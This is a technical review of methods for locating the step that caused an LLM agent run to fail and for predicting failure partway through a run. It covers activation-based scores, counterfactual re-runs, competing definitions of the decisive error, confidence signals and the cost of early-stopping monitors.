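Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a method called OAT on 100 successful runs and no failures. It represents each step as a list of activations and learns how these lists usually change as a successful run progresses. For a failed run, it calculates the activations expected at each step, ĥ(t), and compares them with the actual ones, h(t):

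anomaly score = ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖²

The score is the squared distance between the two lists. OAT can flag the steps with the highest scores, or every step whose score exceeds a threshold set from other successful runs.

Yeh and colleagues report that OAT was 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting methods and used no tokens. They also report F1 scores 20% higher on runs from the benchmark used for training and 7% higher on Who&When. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are errors with the share of errors that the method flags. If steps 4 and 9 are errors and OAT flags 4 and 5, both shares are one half, and so is F1.

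These scores can't be compared with step accuracy, because a run can have several correct answers. Yeh and colleagues count every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure, even if fixing it alone would not have made the run succeed. In the rainfall run, they would probably count both the download and the missed header.

OAT detects unusual steps, which are not always wrong. It may give a high score to an agent's clever new solution. It may also miss an error such as downloading the 2024 file, because that step looks much like downloading the right one.

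*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* introduces SOAP, which learns from failed runs instead. Even in a failed run, most steps are ordinary, so the main patterns in the activations mostly reflect ordinary work. SOAP gives a high score S to steps that fit a chosen set of these patterns poorly. The steps that look worst are often consequences of the error, though, so SOAP passes some of their score back to the steps they relied on:

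final score = S + γB

B is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention the model paid to the earlier step while reading each of them. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of B passes back to the earlier step.

Suppose steps 4, 9 and 12 of the rainfall run have scores of 3, 4 and 2, so step 9 looks worst. Step 9 draws heavily on step 4, with a weight of 0.8, and step 12 draws on it with a weight of 0.2. With γ = 1 and the other steps ignored:

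Step 4: 3 + (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2) = 6.6

Step 9: 4 + 2 = 6

Step 12: 2 + 0 = 2

Step 4 now has the highest score. The method depends on attention reflecting real dependence, which it does only roughly.

The SOAP paper compares SOAP with other methods on the same held-out half of Who&When. All the methods in this table used a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Training data | Short logs | Long logs |
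|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, plain prompt | None | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| ErrorProbe | None | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| OAT | Successful runs | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| SOAP | Failed runs | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP does well for such a small model, but the test included only about 29 long logs. Its designers also set aside 20% of the runs, about 25 short logs and 12 long ones, and used the step labels from those runs to choose γ, the patterns and the model's layers. OAT scores low partly because it was designed to flag a set of errors rather than name one decisive step.

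Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need no labels and no extra training. Many models go through reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn rewards more likely. Comparing the model before and after this training therefore gives a clue to how good an action is. Their "progress advantage" is:

A = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

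β is a positive constant. With β = 1, an action whose probability rose from 10% to 30% scores about 1.1, and one whose probability fell from 20% to 5% scores about −1.4. The calculation uses single tokens, whose scores are then combined for each step. The step with the lowest score, where the implied reward is worst, gets the blame.

The formula measures how much better an action is than the model's average choice, but it is exact only if training found the best possible policy for its objective. The two versions may also differ in writing style or other traits unrelated to the task. Oh and colleagues tried several ways of combining token scores and picked the best for each task, so their results are somewhat better than a developer could expect on new data. On Who&When, they report accuracy approaching that of a method trained for the job.

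Progress advantage is likely to miss mistakes that the scoring model would also make. If that model would also download the 2024 file, step 4 will score well.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Cost of reviewing one run |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRx | Tool descriptions, ideally a policy | At least 3.6 times a plain prompt |
| DeFA | The log | About nine model calls |
| AgenTracer | Over 2,000 labelled failures for training | One reading by a small model |
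| OAT | About 100 successful runs and access to activations | Very little |
| SOAP | Failed runs, a few dozen with step labels, and access to activations | One reading by a small model |
| Progress advantage | The model before and after reinforcement learning | One reading by each version |

A plain prompt to a strong model is a sensible start for runs of up to about ten steps. GPT-5.6 Terra's plain-prompt scores from October 2026 average about 47% on Who&When, weighted by the number of short and long logs. DeFA reached 53% with GLM-5.2. These figures come from different test runs, but they suggest that a better model can provide much of the gain from a more elaborate method.

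Dependency tracing is most attractive for runs of roughly 10 to 30 steps, where DeFA had its largest lead on Who&When. On longer runs, no method here reliably locates the exact step, so a developer should ask for several candidate steps and read the steps around each one. Rule checking is a good choice for runs of any length if the agent has a detailed policy and its mistakes usually contradict tool outputs.

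SOAP is worth trying for a team that has a few dozen labelled failures and an open model. The team can use the same labels to check whether SOAP beats a plain prompt on its own runs. A team with only successful runs could use OAT as an inexpensive first filter, but should expect false leads when agents do something new. AgenTracer's approach makes most sense for a team that can restart its agents from any step and will review enough failures to justify the training.

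For most teams, accuracy will matter more than the price of the model calls. Reviewing 1,000 failures costs about $50 with the GPT-5 judge alone and $180 with the cheaper version of AgentRx. The extra $130 is worth paying if it saves a developer a few hours of investigating wrong diagnoses.

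## Testing the suspected step by changing it and running again

A reviewer who blames step 4 of the rainfall run is claiming that the agent would probably have succeeded with the right file. The reviewer can't confirm this from the log, but can get more direct evidence by supplying the right file at step 4 and running the agent again.

### How a re-run test works

The reviewer first restores everything to its state just before the suspected step, including the agent's conversation and any files or records it had changed. The reviewer then replaces the step, either by making a specific correction, such as downloading the 2025 file, or by having the agent choose again. The agent then continues on its own until it finishes. Because its choices are partly random, the reviewer repeats this process several times.

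The test also needs a control. From the same restored state, the agent repeats its original step and then continues, again several times. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use five continuations of each kind and subtract one success rate from the other:

causal repair = success rate with the new step − success rate with the original step

The subtraction removes the successes that the agent would have had anyway.

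### Thirty continuations of the rainfall run

Suppose the reviewer restarts the rainfall agent ten times from each of three points.

| Where the agent restarts | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 4, so that it chooses a file again | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
| After step 4, with the 2024 file downloaded | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| After step 9, with the "2024" header ignored | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

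The largest drop, 60 points, is at step 4, so that step contributed most to the failure. In the two runs that recovered from it, the agent read the header at step 9 and went back for the right file. It never recovered after ignoring the header, so step 9 was its last chance to correct the error.

Ten re-runs from each point still leave a lot of uncertainty, though. If step 4 made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time, so the step probably matters, but the true drop could be anywhere from about 16 to 80 points. The evidence about step 9 is much weaker, because an agent that still recovered 20% of the time would fail all ten re-runs in about one test out of nine. With 100 re-runs from each point and the same success rates, the intervals for those rates would narrow to 71–87%, 13–29% and 0–4%.

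Restarting ten times from every step of the run would take 120 continuations. A reviewer who already suspects steps 4 and 9 needs only the 30 in the table, so it makes sense to read the log first and test a shortlist of steps.

### Luck and second chances

If an agent recovers without help in 20% of re-runs, a reviewer who makes an irrelevant change at each of five steps, re-running once after each, has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵) and could blame the wrong step. AgenTracer's training labels may contain such errors. In Canale and Soulis's simulated retail office, agents restarted at random points with their original action succeeded 27.7% of the time.

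Restarting also gives the agent another chance at every later step, so a run can succeed after a correction that made no difference. Suppose again that the rainfall agent chose the wrong weather station at step 2 and switched to the right one at step 3. If the reviewer corrects step 2 and lets the agent continue, it will choose a file again at step 4 and succeed about 8 times in 10. The control also gets a new choice at step 4, so it would succeed about as often, as long as the agent switches stations again. The difference is zero, so step 2 was not the problem.

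Running the whole task again is even less informative. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed web runs from three multi-agent systems and repeated the tasks from the start. The same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Yet re-running the task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, fixed at most 6.9% of the failures in three attempts. So in roughly a quarter of the re-runs, the agents avoided the original failure but failed differently. A developer who sees the original failure disappear could easily credit a change that had no effect.

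Luan and colleagues also built a tool that feeds the agents their recorded responses up to a chosen step and then lets them act freely. Changing one suspicious step with this tool rescued 20% of the failures. Some of these rescues may be luck. Canale and Soulis point out that earlier replay methods, including this one, did not report a matched control at the same step.

### Rival definitions of the decisive step

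Re-run results also show how much published definitions differ. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), and the papers that introduced Who&When and AgentForesight all give definitions that can be applied to the rainfall run.

| Definition | Step in the rainfall run |
|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues: the earliest mistake whose correction rescues the run | 4 |
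| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, formula: the earliest step where some acceptable replacement could lead to success | 1 |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, explanation: the earliest error from which no continuation recovers | 9 |
| Shah: the latest step at which choosing again clearly helps | 9, with enough re-runs |
| Naagarajan and Streif: the earliest change to the records after which the correct actions can't reach the goal | None |

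Zhang, Yin and colleagues consider only steps that contain a mistake, which rules out steps 1 to 3. In their definition, the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which is unclear. If that means correcting every later error too, then correcting any mistake would rescue the run, and so would changing the harmless choice of station at step 2. A re-run test avoids this problem by using whatever the agent does after the change.

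Under the formula from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, a step can qualify even if it wasn't wrong. Step 1 qualifies, for example, because the rainfall agent could have opened with a different but equally sensible search and then chosen the right file at step 4. Their explanation of the formula, however, describes a point of no return. Step 9 fits that description, as far as ten re-runs can show, but step 4 doesn't, because the agent recovers from it 2 times in 10. They presumably meant an actual error, since the models that checked their labels for naturally failed runs had to confirm that one existed.

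Shah's rule addresses the problem of second chances. Choosing again at any of steps 1 to 3 lets the agent redo step 4, so all of these steps seem to matter, and the rule therefore picks the latest step with a statistically clear effect. But this can pick too late a step, and the choice can depend on the number of re-runs, which shouldn't affect where the error is located. For example, choosing again at step 9 rescues only 2 runs in 10, yet with 100 re-runs that effect is clear and the rule picks step 9. With ten re-runs, two successes are too few to exclude zero under the method Shah uses for effects, so the rule picks step 4.

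Naagarajan and Streif ask whether a perfect agent could still reach the goal after a given step, while a re-run test measures what the actual agent does. An agent that downloads the wrong file can still download the right one, so by their definition no step before the final report is decisive. Of 596 failed customer service runs, they found only 66 (11.1%) in which an action had made the goal unreachable. In the others, the agent left the job unfinished when it could still have been completed.

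Qi and colleagues tell their judge to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to act correctly but made the error anyway. The choice between steps 4 and 9 then depends on whether the download link showed the year, as it does under Rahman and colleagues' rule.

A developer who wants to prevent the failure should look for the largest drop, which is at step 4. The point of no return is more useful for deciding how late a monitor can intervene. Step accuracies are not directly comparable between benchmarks that define "decisive error" differently.

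### Do the suspected steps hold up?

The best result for human labels comes from RootSE, the benchmark of 102 failed coding runs introduced in *TrajAudit*. Two annotators independently chose a step in every run, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 before discussion. For 30 randomly selected runs, the annotators then wrote a correction for the labelled step without consulting the reference solution, and the agent succeeded in all 30 when it continued from the corrected step.

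This is strong evidence that a good correction at the labelled step can rescue the run. It is weaker evidence that the step is the earliest or only place where a correction would work, and the researchers do not claim that it is the unique cause. The account of the check mentions no control runs that kept the original step. The benchmark also includes only runs that failed exactly one test, which probably makes them easier to rescue.

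A language model's suspicions do much worse in such tests. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model divide each failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, then propose an error for each part. The model edited the lead agent's plan or instructions at the suspected error, and the agents continued from there three times. The researchers counted a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeeded, and as refuted if the agents usually followed the edit but got little closer to the answer.

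Ma and colleagues made 234 edits across three sets of question-answering runs, which validated 49 suspicions, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The remaining 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents had not carried out the edit. In one case, a web agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of an article after the edit, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

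"Refuted" is probably too strong for some of these results. The model may have found a real error but written a poor correction, or a second error may have caused the run to fail. "Validated" may also be too strong, because the researchers compared the edited runs with the original failure instead of with new continuations without the edit. If an agent would recover on its own 20% of the time, a useless edit would pass the two-out-of-three test about 10% of the time.

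Many attribution methods have a model predict the effect of changing a step instead of running the agent again. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, EMFA, which selects up to four suspicious steps and has a model judge whether a small repair to each would have prevented the failure. If several repairs seem sufficient, EMFA chooses between them using rules about responsibility, which, for example, distinguish the agent that wrote a bad plan from the one that carried it out.

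EMFA beat the previous best step accuracy on Who&When by 3.45 points (two runs out of 58) on the long logs and by 4.40 points on the short ones. But the labels also come from people imagining what a correction would have done, so matching them shows that the model's predictions agree with the annotators' judgments, not that the repairs would work.

Canale and Soulis tested such expectations by giving 13 recent models 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and asking each model for one replacement action per run to put it back on course. With these replacements, between 35% and 56% of the continuations succeeded, depending on the model. Grok 4.7 had the best result after subtracting the control, at 51 points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was statistically clear after correcting for the number of comparisons.

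Even the repairs that leading models propose fail about half the time, at least when the repair is a single action. Models that most often agreed with the others on which step was at fault were only somewhat better at repairing runs (rank correlation 0.43).

Re-running also exposes a shortcut that can inflate scores based on labels: always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif found that this rule was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined, largely because the labels put failures without a decisive step near the end by convention. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change only the last step, its causal repair fell from 45 points to 28.

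### When several repairs work

A successful re-run shows that one change was enough, but other changes might also have worked. In one of the retail runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and email him about it. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and after each rewrite four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one in the control. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none in the control. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, which led to no successes, compared with three in the control.

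A benchmark with one labelled step would count at least one of the two working repairs as wrong. Canale and Soulis accept both, reasoning that an operator mainly wants a correction that works. Accepting both is reasonable for repair but less helpful for finding where the error began.

Long runs often contain several attempts at the task, and each attempt can have its own error. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the labels uncertain in 14 of them. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans that went wrong in different places.

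Sometimes a failure needs two mistakes together, and then testing one step at a time exaggerates the importance of each. Shah simulated a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again:

Neither step chosen again: 100% of runs fail

One step chosen again: 30% fail

Both steps chosen again: 9% fail

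Tested alone, each step seems to account for 70 points, which would total 140, but choosing both again removes only 91. Shah divides the 91 points using Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be chosen again. Each step removes 70 points if it goes first and 21 if it goes second, so its share is 45.5. The simulation's estimates were 44 and 45. The method needs many more re-runs than a test of a single step, and Shah has checked it only on simulated runs with a known cause.

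### Corrections that give away the answer

A correction can make a run succeed by supplying the solution. If the reviewer replaces step 12 of the rainfall run with a report of the true figure, every continuation will succeed, but the reviewer won't learn where the agent went wrong. A new plan at step 1 can have the same effect less obviously if it happens to warn the agent about files from the wrong year. Some of RootSE's corrections may have helped in this way, because the annotators could replace the agent's faulty reasoning with a correct diagnosis or plan.

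Canale and Soulis limit the problem by allowing only one action and deleting free text, such as the stated reason for a refund, so that a model can't pass instructions to the agent. The action can still contain the answer, such as the correct refund amount. That is fair if the information was available to the agent at that step.

Having the agent choose again requires no outside help, and in the rainfall run this is enough to show that step 4 matters. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, the method won't work and the reviewer has to supply a correction. That correction should use only what the agent knew or could have looked up by that step.

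### Restoring the past

All of these tests assume that the reviewer can return to an earlier state, but restoring a saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. Although the saved copies were identical, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run with a 5% tool failure rate, and 20 differed with a 20% rate.

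The differences arose because the saved state omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Recording that position removed every difference. A reviewer who only compared restored copies with each other would have missed the problem, because all five copies of each state behaved alike. Copies of the same state also use the same random numbers to determine tool failures, so ten continuations from them may be less informative than ten independent ones.

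None of these differences changed the script's final result. To compare success rates, restored runs need to have the same chance of success as the original, but they don't need to repeat it exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend that researchers measure and report how well restored runs match unaltered ones. They found that none of the earlier re-run methods they reviewed included this check.

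Websites are harder to restore because the reviewer doesn't control them. Recorded pages can take the agent back to step 3 of the rainfall run, but after a different choice at step 4 it may request a page that nobody saved. If the weather service has since moved the 2025 file to the top of its list on the live site, the agent will do better whether or not the correction helped. Running the controls on the same day as the changed runs at least gives both the same websites, and it also guards against updates to the model, which its provider may make without notice.

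Some actions can't be undone. An agent that has emailed a customer or paid a bill would do it again in every continuation, so these tests need a simulated or isolated copy of the system. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools for this reason, and Canale and Soulis use a simulated office where they can replay every recorded action and check that the responses are identical.

These tests require more information than ordinary logs contain. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs because a run can't be restored from the agents' messages alone. They had to modify the agents' software to save each step, which took considerable engineering work, and then run the tasks again to collect new failures. A team that wants to test its diagnoses should therefore save the full state at each step before anything goes wrong.

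## Predicting failure from part of a run

Re-running an agent can show which step made a run fail, but only after the run has used up its time and money. A monitor that detected a failing run halfway through could stop it and save the rest. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the high scores published for such monitors, often AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, come mostly from separating hard tasks from easy ones. Early in a run, the monitors tested in the paper could barely predict which attempts at the same task would fail.

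### Four kinds of signal

The simplest signal is the agent's stated confidence. The harness prompts the agent for a confidence score from 0 to 100 at each step, and a low score counts as a warning. This method works with any model, but it relies on the agent's ability to judge its own work. The rainfall agent, for example, might well report a confidence of 90 after downloading the wrong file.

Token probabilities are a less direct measure of doubt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one, and low probabilities for the tokens it writes suggest hesitation. For a step of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual summary is:

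perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A step has a perplexity of 1 if the model gave every token in it a probability of 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a perplexity of about 2.3. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Neither measure is available for most closed models, and both can be low even when the model writes a wrong command.

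A monitor can also use behaviour visible in the log alone, such as repeated actions, error messages and loops. Finally, developers with access to the model's activations can train a probe on activations from past runs to predict whether a whole run will fail. The probes described earlier looked instead for the step that contained the error.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals on 2,183 web runs by five models. A classifier using 31 behavioural features scored AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85, depending on the model and benchmark. Stated confidence, averaged over the steps so far, scored 0.54 to 0.69 and did worse than the classifier in all ten comparisons. However, the study counts a partial run as failing only from the first serious uncorrected error onwards. The scores therefore measure how well a monitor detects that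 a run has already gone wrong, which is easier than predicting that it will.

### Confidence during a research task

*Last Step Matters*, published in August 2026, tests whether an agent's confidence during a run predicts the final outcome. Five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered 646 hard questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart require persistent web searching, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level academic questions. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per run, and reported its confidence at every step.

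The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence at different points in the run, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The mean score across models and benchmarks was 0.85 at the end of a run. No signal had a mean above 0.60 at the halfway point, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. The four token-probability measures did worse than stated confidence throughout. Combining all five signals in a trained classifier did not help, and using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway score only from 0.60 to 0.62.

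These scores lead to poor decisions. Suppose a monitor flags every run whose confidence is below 90%. At the halfway point, it would flag almost every run. It would catch 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, the same rule would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs would be failures.

The agents were also badly overconfident. Their mean confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. AUROC depends only on how a signal ranks the runs, so overconfidence alone does not explain the low score. If every confidence estimate were 40 points too high, subtracting 40 from each would remove the overconfidence without changing the AUROC.

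A more serious concern is that the main experiment asked the agent to rate how likely its next search or page visit was to return useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. A good search can be part of a bad run, so a weak link between these ratings and the outcome is not surprising. Two other prompts that asked about the final answer showed the same pattern, but the researchers tested them with only one model on two benchmarks.

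### Path switching

The proposed explanation for the weak early signal is path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. Confidence in the old path is then a poor predictor of whether the new one will work.

In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to name a person who was headmaster of a school in the 1940s to 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. At step 3, it switched to the Nobel Prize clue, and its confidence fell to 60%. At step 4, it combined the two clues with a confidence of 55%, the lowest of the run. This search led to the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and the agent's confidence rose to 95%. A monitor that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one at step 4.

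A search for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch of approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% of runs on the academic questions. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches in 200 hand-labelled runs.

Confidence did become more informative after the last switch. In the five steps before it, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. To check that hard questions were not responsible, the researchers divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts had succeeded:

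| Successful attempts | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3–5 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6–8 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Confidence improved by a similar amount in all three groups, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the pattern. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the end of switching, because five steps after the last switch a run is also closer to its end, and the agent may have found more evidence by then. The result is of limited use for live monitoring, because nobody knows that a switch is the last one until the run is over.

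If path switching is the cause, confidence should predict outcomes better in work where changing direction is harder. An agent that abandons a web search has nothing to undo, but one that has edited files must either undo its changes or work around them. On TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, confidence halfway through a run predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three of the models, and only 50% of the runs contained a switch. This fits the explanation, but the scores compare runs of different tasks, so confidence may only have reflected how hard each task was.

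An agent's own confidence is usually the better predictor of failure, but in one experiment an outside model did better halfway through the run. GLM-5.1 read prefixes of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and rated the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. At the halfway point, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence predicted failure better, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.81. An outside model may be better at detecting an unproductive search, while the agent may be better at judging an answer once it has one. But harder questions also lead to more failed searches, so part of GLM-5.1's early lead could come from question difficulty.

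*Last Step Matters* recommends letting a research run finish, then restarting it if the agent's final confidence is below 90% and telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than a method that made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped below 80%. The result held for both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

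### Two tasks and twenty runs

Most studies of failure prediction pool runs of many tasks, so their AUROC partly reflects how hard each task is. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how large this effect can be with an example in which an agent attempted two software tasks ten times each and solved one task nine times and the other only once.

Now take a predictor that never looks at a run. It gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs:

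| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The predictor works well for choosing which task to attempt, but it can't help decide which of a task's ten attempts to stop.

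In this example, 18 of the 100 pairs compare runs of the same task. That share, w, shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and the pooled score is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

In a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, w was about 0.0007. Pooled AUROC, the usual score, therefore barely reflects how well a monitor predicts failure within a task, which is the ability it needs. If a monitor went from guessing to perfect prediction within every task and its ranking across tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.001.

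A predictor can also use task difficulty without seeing past attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model that reaches 0.84 on unseen software tasks using only features of the task, before the agent starts.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

For their main experiments, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Three contain software tasks, and the fourth also covers other kinds of assistant work. They trained their own predictors on features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the text of the run. They also tested three published systems. Automata reduces a run to a sequence of activities, and EarlyEval predicts outcomes early so that developers can stop evaluation runs before they finish. The third, a monitor by Dubey, had a within-task AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57 even late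 in a run.

| Predictor | When it predicts | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, Llama agents | Before the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour and text, Llama agents | After 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour and text, Llama agents | After 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour and text, Qwen3-Coder | After 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Automata, Llama agents | After 1 turn | 0.57 | 0.51 |
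| EarlyEval, Qwen3-Coder | Before the run | Up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| EarlyEval, Qwen3-Coder | At the end | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

Probes on activations did no better, with a mean within-task AUROC of about 0.51 over the first ten turns on two open models. Faulty probes probably don't explain this result, because the probes could predict other things from the same activations almost perfectly, such as which repository the agent was working in. For one of the models, the data rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, though a small effect remains possible.

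Predictions improved as the run went on, at least for the weaker agents. In a fixed set of Llama runs lasting at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Keeping the set fixed matters because short runs would otherwise drop out of the later comparisons.

Weaker agents' failures were also easier to predict. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Each model had only about 59 pairs on average, so the individual figures are rough, but the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance. One plausible reason is that a weak agent often fails in obvious ways, such as repeating a broken command, whereas a strong agent's failed attempt may look much like its successful ones until the final test.

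Measuring progress as a percentage can make a monitor look better than it is, because the percentage depends on the run's final length. A live monitor can count turns, but it can't calculate that percentage until the run ends. Automata scored 0.63 when predicting at 25% of the run and 0.57 at a fixed turn, with a similar amount of the run visible. Predicting from final length alone scored 0.61, so much of the difference probably came from leaked information about length. *Last Step Matters* also uses percentages, so even its modest halfway scores could be slightly too high.

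These within-task results compare an agent's successful and failed runs of the same task, so they apply only to tasks with both outcomes. Those tasks make up between 22% and 41% of the total in these collections. But they are also where a monitor would be most useful, because another attempt could turn out differently.

### When stopping early saves money

A monitor can be better than chance and still cost more than it saves. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, measure the cost per solved task with and without a monitor. Let g be the share of the agent's costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original bill, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Then:

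cost per success with monitor ÷ cost per success without = (1 − g + m) ÷ (1 − r)

A monitor that stops runs early lowers the cost per success only if the share of costs it avoids is greater than the share it adds plus the share of successful runs it stops. Suppose it avoids 20% of the costs and adds 2% of its own. Each success then costs 9% less than before if the monitor stops 10% of the runs that would have succeeded (0.82/0.90), but 2.5% more if it stops 20% of them (0.82/0.80).

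StopLoss keeps m low by using small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on past runs and their outcomes. At step 5 and every third step after that, it reads the three most recent steps. Its AUROC at the first check was between 0.60 and 0.65. The table shows results for its main version on two sets of coding tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| Tasks and agent | Change in cost per success | Successes kept | Failures stopped |
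|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

The 4.5% saving came from stopping 6 of 119 failures, but the monitor also stopped 3 of 306 runs that would have succeeded. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the saving is much larger, but the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, so the saving would not be worthwhile for someone who needs those solutions.

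Large models made better predictions in some cases but often cost more than they saved. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.75 on Claude Sonnet 4.6's Verified runs. It saved 16% of the agent's original cost, but monitoring added 45%, so the cost per success rose by 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on the GPT-5.6 Luna runs cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent running the agent on every task. The agent was more expensive to run on Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and there all three Claude models used as monitors saved more than they cost, lowering the cost per success by 17% to 29%.

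StopLoss did not hold task difficulty fixed. Each agent attempted each task once, so there were no repeated attempts to compare. The test tasks were new to the monitor, so it could not have memorised their outcomes, but it could still have recognised hard tasks. The main ranking score compares runs that have spent similar amounts, which controls for spending but not for difficulty. The savings are real for this mix of tasks, but a policy of skipping tasks that look hard and expensive might achieve some of the same savings without monitoring.

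Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested that alternative by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Each policy chose which tasks to attempt and was scored on the number of different tasks solved. With 2 million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks likely to succeed using few tokens solved 162 of 500 tasks, compared with 53 for one that took the tasks in turn. The first policy's information about difficulty came partly from another model's results on the same tasks. It was also given each task's average token use, which a developer would normally have to estimate.

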